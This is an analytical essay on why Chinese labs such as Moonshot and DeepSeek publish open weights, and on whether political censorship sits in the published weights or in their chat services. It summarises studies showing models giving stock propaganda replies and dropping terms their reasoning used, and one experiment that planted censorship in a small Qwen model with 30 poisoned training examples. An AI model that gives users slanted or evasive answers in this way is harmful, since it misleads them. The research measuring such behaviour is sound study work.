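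After DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot lost much of the attention it had received in 2024. The Wire China reports that Moonshot began opening its models after DeepSeek's success. Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher, told the magazine that once a leading company does something, "it's safer to follow that path than to not". In July 2025 Moonshot released K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

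A Moonshot developer gave the reasons in a blog post that month, and Kellogg (2025) shared extracts in English in *Bluesky Thread*. The first was reputation, because the developer thought K2 would have got far less attention as a closed service. The developer also wanted outsiders' help. Within a day of the release, they had produced a version for Apple's machine-learning software and a compressed one, work that Moonshot didn't have enough people to do.

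The developer thought a more important reason was that publishing the weights forces Moonshot to improve the model itself. A closed chatbot can hide dozens of models and many hand-built workflows behind one interface, so users can't tell how good any single model is. When the weights are published, other people have to be able to get good results from the model without those additions.

In a Reddit Q&A in November 2025, Yang and colleagues said they embraced open source because the pursuit of AGI should unite people, not divide them. Yicai's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot would keep its open-source strategy. When someone asked about a closed model, the team answered, half-jokingly, that it might make one if the model got too dangerous.

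By March 2026 Yang was making a commercial case for open models. In a speech at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, he said that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a standard, and that hardware makers often had to run them to prove their products' performance (summarized in GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026)). In an interview at the forum (China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*), he said that if open and closed models become about equally capable, the open ones could win because more developers will build on them and more companies will distribute them. They would then generate more tokens in total, and so more economic value.

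Yang's two positions are partly compatible. In 2024 he assumed that open models would stay behind, and in 2026 he described what would happen if they didn't. But his later argument is about the total value that everyone creates with an open model. It doesn't show that the company that trained the model will get enough of that value to pay for the next one.

### From a credit line to a contract

Moonshot's licences show it becoming more concerned with that problem. It released K2 under a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added a condition that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Moonshot was asking large companies for credit rather than money, which suited its first aim of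 building a reputation.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in files of 1.56 terabytes, and quotes its stricter licence. Under the new condition, a business that sells access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

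The threshold went from $20 million a month for a single product with K2 to $20 million a year for a whole group of companies with K3, which would apply to any large cloud provider, presumably including Alibaba. Liang counts on DeepSeek's low costs to keep other hosts from undercutting it, whereas Moonshot can negotiate terms with large hosts. On the day the weights came out, seven providers offered K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

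Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" in its own materials and not claiming that the licence is open source. But Moonshot called K3 its "most powerful open-source coding model to date" in a press release quoted in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026).

For the 11 days between the launch and the release of the weights, customers could get the model only from Moonshot. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days because it ran out of computing capacity. So in the short term, some of the customers other hosts served were ones Moonshot would have had to turn away.

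### Would they stop if they were winning?

LatePost raised a well-known objection with Zhou, quoting his former Microsoft colleague Harry Shum as saying that the company in first place is always closed and the one in second place opens its source. Lambert similarly thinks that most Chinese AI companies have much the same core strategy as OpenAI or Anthropic, and that they first opened their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. A company with those motives might close its models once it had plenty of customers.

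The Moonshot developer's first reason and Yang's remarks in 2024 both support this view. Zhou replied to Shum that open systems such as Spark had become mainstream. That suggests an open model can win, but not whether Alibaba would keep Qwen open if it did. Yang's 2026 argument is a better answer, because a company in the lead would also benefit if more developers built on its model.

Moonshot has come close enough to the top to partly test the objection. It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot still published the weights, TechNode reported on 5 November (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). So the company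 didn't close its models as soon as it caught up with most American rivals. Whether it would publish a model clearly ahead of everyone else's is still unknown.

Safety could become a reason for Moonshot to stop releasing its weights, as the team's joke on Reddit suggested. So far the company has changed the model instead of withholding it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the training data before it released the weights. Alibaba says it also removed data that would improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training data, but it kept that model closed.

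Alibaba's behaviour doesn't fit Shum's rule very well, since it closed a flagship model that was behind Kimi on at least one important test. How each company earns money may explain more than its rank does.

### The landlord and the model seller

Moonshot is the kind of company that Tsai said would struggle. It has no large cloud business, so it must sell access to the same models it gives away. In May 2026 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, about 100 times its annual recurring revenue, which its financial adviser put at over $200 million. Its output price for K3 was $15, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

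This business is more workable than it sounds. Most customers will pay somebody to host a model of K3's size, and Moonshot's licence gives it some control over the larger hosts. Moonshot is also the only host for the first days after each launch. It sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast, at twice the normal price for most tokens.

Alibaba can earn money from people who build on Qwen by renting them computers. It should therefore lose less than Moonshot by publishing its best model, yet in late 2026 Moonshot publishes its flagship and Alibaba does not. One explanation is that Alibaba can profit from open models even if the best one isn't Qwen. It can rent computers to people who run DeepSeek's models, and it has a stake in Moonshot, in which it reportedly invested $800 million. This lets it keep Qwen4-Max for paying customers.

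## How the labs combine open weights with censored chat services

Liang discusses open source at length in the July 2024 interview and again in the May 2026 transcript, but doesn't mention censorship or China's content rules in either. Neither the interviewer nor the investors asked about them. The reasons Alibaba's and Moonshot's leaders give for open models, described above, concern customers, reputation and developers, and would apply equally in a country without political censorship. Those leaders have given many other talks and may have addressed the subject in one of them.

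The executives' silence about the censorship rules doesn't show what they think of them. A Chinese executive who criticised the rules in public could endanger the company's chat service, one who praised them could worry customers abroad, and one with no view would have no reason to mention them.

DeepSeek acknowledges filtering in its terms of service. According to nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*, the terms allow the company to review what users do, set up "risk-filtering mechanisms" and build databases for recognising illegal content, all to comply with the law.

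### Liang's claim that the models are the same

Liang comes closest to the subject when he tells the investors why a company with more traffic, such as Tencent, couldn't take DeepSeek's app users by hosting its open model. In the unconfirmed transcript, he says of the open model and the one DeepSeek hosts, "They are the same" (是一样的). He adds that DeepSeek wouldn't publish a worse model and keep a better one for its own service.

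If that is literally true, any political training is in both copies, so a difference between the app's answer and a downloaded copy's answer must come from something outside the model itself. The cause could be the service filter, hidden instructions that the company places before each conversation, or settings such as web search and the amount of randomness. Because of randomness, the same model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

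But Liang was talking about quality and may only have meant that the two are equally capable. Two versions of a model can score the same in mathematics and still differ on Taiwan. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added just 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the result. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell.

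### Telling a filter from training

A tester can put the same question to the company's app, its API and a downloaded copy of the model to find out where a refusal comes from.

| Where the question goes | What can shape the answer |
|---|---|
| Downloaded copy with no added instructions | Training |
| The company's API | Training, the API's filter, hidden instructions |
| The company's app | Training, the app's filter, hidden instructions, web search |

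If all three refuse, the cause is probably training. If only the downloaded copy answers, the cause is the company's service. The tester needs to use the same version of the model each time and repeat every question, because the answers can vary randomly.

API tests alone miss some of the censorship that app users see. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried several services by hand and found censorship of whole conversations as well as single answers. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes suggested a change of topic and then erased the conversation from the user's history.

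None of the studies below puts one set of questions through all three routes, but between them they cover most of the ground.

### DeepSeek's weights and DeepSeek's API

Naseh and colleagues have the best evidence on censorship trained into the model, because they tested R1's published weights, where DeepSeek's service filter can't interfere. They collected questions from Reddit and Twitter about subjects that Chinese censors delete, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more. They then removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, since a study can otherwise mistake ordinary safety training for political censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an older set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, largely because the requests were harmful in themselves.

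The researchers kept only the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, so that collection can't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote a separate set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. Its lowest rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward.

R1 seldom refused outright. In 97% of the 10,030 cases, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock reply praising China or its government. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it said that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". But when the researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate articles that Chinese censors had deleted, they saw no censorship. The training seems to have shaped how R1 responds to direct questions without removing its ability to handle the material.

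The researchers also put the 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, which R1 builds on, through Microsoft's cloud. V3 censored 13% of them. The questions were chosen because R1 censored them, so this comparison exaggerates the gap between the two models. But China Media Project (2025) found a gap in the same direction with its own questions. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of them and the original R1 to 30%. An updated version, R1-0528, gave more stock answers that read like statements from Party representatives. So DeepSeek's models became more censored during the months when the company was becoming famous for openness.

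The API adds at least a thin filter. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics, each linked to at least one article the authorities had suppressed. For four topics, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which comes from the service, not the weights. For eight more, it returned nothing. In another 72 cases, about 11%, R1's written reasoning used the topic's key words but its final answer contained none of them. None of this happened with 20 control topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

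Either training or software applied after the reasoning could have produced those 72 answers, and testing the API alone can't show which. Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and compared V3's answers with R1's. The words missing from R1's answers included "transparency", "objective" and "policy".

Qiu and colleagues report far lower censorship rates than Naseh and colleagues. The counting method is a more likely reason than the one Qiu and colleagues suggest. A stock reply about Taiwan mentions Taiwan, so a search for missing key words doesn't count it as censored. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the other team tested distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output and might be more strictly moderated. That can't be the reason, since Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the questions.

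Pan and Xu asked nine Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time. The foreign models refused at most 3% of the time, and between 6% and 10% of their scored answers were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

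Pan and Xu found that the gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which suggests that politics explains much of it, though Chinese models might also know less or suit different customers. They caution that their study can't prove the regulations caused the gap. They also used APIs, so their figures for DeepSeek mix the effects of its filter with those of its training. For example, they mention that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao. A crude keyword filter could easily make that mistake, but so could a badly trained model.

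### Qwen and Kimi

The clearest sign of a service filter comes from Alibaba. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 questions on a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and counted only 13 clear refusals, mostly about Tiananmen. Alibaba's official chat site, running the same model, was much stricter and blocked many questions that the downloaded copy had answered. They give no figure for the site and couldn't see how it worked. Still, the comparison shows that most of the censorship for this model was in the service rather than in the model itself.

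That doesn't make QwQ-32B politically neutral. The questions were in English, and R1 had selected them. The researchers were looking for refusals and stock replies, so a reasoned answer that agreed with the government's position would have counted as uncensored.

The main figures for Kimi come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI tested Moonshot's open-weight K2 Thinking in November 2025. It asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each model went along with. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model went along with about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about level with DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI calls the most censored Chinese model it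 had tested. The comparison also included Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, so CAISI evidently found it less censored than R1-0528.

CAISI isn't a neutral party. When it published its first study of DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports, as the study's main finding on censorship, that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. CAISI chose which narratives to count, and it enlarged the set before testing Kimi, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable. But academic researchers who don't share CAISI's mission found the same tendency in DeepSeek's models, so the direction of CAISI's results is believable, though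 the exact ratio deserves less weight.

For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI ran the published weights on rented GPUs, so DeepSeek's service filter could not have affected the results. A censorship score from these tests could have been better evidence, but the evaluation covers only capability and cost.

### Does the language of the question matter?

The studies disagree about how much the language of a question matters. CAISI's score for Kimi is almost four times as high in Chinese as in English. When Naseh and colleagues translated their English questions, R1 censored more than 99% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Pan and Xu found that both Chinese and foreign models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that this difference was small compared with the gap between the two groups of models.

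Tests of consumer chatbots show less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, with more than 100 prompts and found almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) tested five chatbots, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time and readily repeated the claims in both English and Mandarin.

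One possible explanation is that a company trains its model mainly on Chinese examples, because Chinese assessors will test it in Chinese, and then adds a filter to the app that works in any language. That would produce a large language gap in the weights and a small one in the app. This explanation doesn't fit R1 well, since R1's weights censored English questions heavily. The studies also used different questions and scoring methods, which could account for much of the disagreement.

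### Changing the answers after release

In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 300 censored topics and published the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues gave R1-1776 all 10,030 questions that the original R1 had censored, and it censored none of them.

The researchers compared R1-1776's answers to 600 of the questions with those the original R1 gave when they got past its censorship, and used two OpenAI models to judge which were more accurate. One rated the original's answers more accurate 62.5% of the time and the other 58%. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989. Because the judges were AI models, these percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that retraining can introduce errors while removing censorship.

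Companies can also use a Chinese model to train a new one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that trained a model on the output of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. V4 Flash generated the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model generated the answer that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The test used 152 pairs of questions but only one pair of models, and CTGT had designed its model for financial work. The result matches what Naseh and colleagues found for the distilled versions of R1. In their Taiwan experiment, however, censorship did pass to a new model when the training examples included censored answers.

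*Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is less optimistic. It found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", the Party's policy of steering public opinion as well as blocking what it dislikes. This is compatible with Perplexity's success, because refusals are easy to recognise and count, while choices of emphasis are much harder to notice and therefore to correct.

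### Two ways to read the evidence

China's rules can be read as governing services and leaving published weights largely alone. Under this reading, companies register and filter their chatbots, and release models that outsiders can use as they please. The official figures give this some support because they count services and apps. CEIAS reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025. QwQ-32B also fits this reading well. If this reading is right, open release and domestic censorship have little effect on each other.

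On the other reading, a company trains one model for both its chat service and its open release, so rules written for chatbots in China also affect the models that people download elsewhere. R1 fits this reading, and so does Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese. China's standard encourages this approach because its 90% pass mark applies before any filtering. If DeepSeek's hosted model meets that mark and Liang's statement is literally true, the model DeepSeek publishes meets it too.

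Pan and Xu also found evidence for the second reading. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused only 10% of their questions, while the three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate.

Some political slant could get into the weights without the company choosing it. Chinese text online has already been censored, and Fortune (2026) cites research suggesting that state media also influences American models through shared training data. This may explain why models from both countries are more guarded in Chinese. It does not explain R1's stock replies well, because they appear in place of the model's normal reasoning. V3 and R1 also share a base model, so the difference between them probably comes from later training, which DeepSeek controls.

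The one-model reading therefore seems more accurate for DeepSeek, and the services reading seems more accurate for at least one Qwen model. Kimi is harder to classify, because its low score in English and high score in Chinese could result from deliberate training for the Chinese market or from censored Chinese text in its training data.

On either reading, the companies face little conflict, because they can comply with censorship rules at home and still publish their models abroad. If they do train one model for both purposes, foreign users have to find and remove political training they did not ask for.

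DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot could settle the question most directly by showing whether the weights they assessed for their Chinese service match the ones they published. Outsiders could partly answer it by giving the published weights a test like the official one, in Chinese and with no filter. If the weights passed comfortably, the company had probably trained them to pass. If they failed while the same company's app was legally open to the public in China, either the company was using a different version there or officials weren't enforcing the pass mark.

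Testing a model before and after the later stages of training would also help, wherever a company publishes both versions. A large rise in stock replies between the two would suggest a deliberate choice, while a slant already present in the earlier version probably came from the data. The strongest evidence against the one-model reading would be regular releases of a less censored version for foreign users. The Taiwan experiment suggests that making two versions would take little technical work, although each version used in China would still have to pass through the official assessment.
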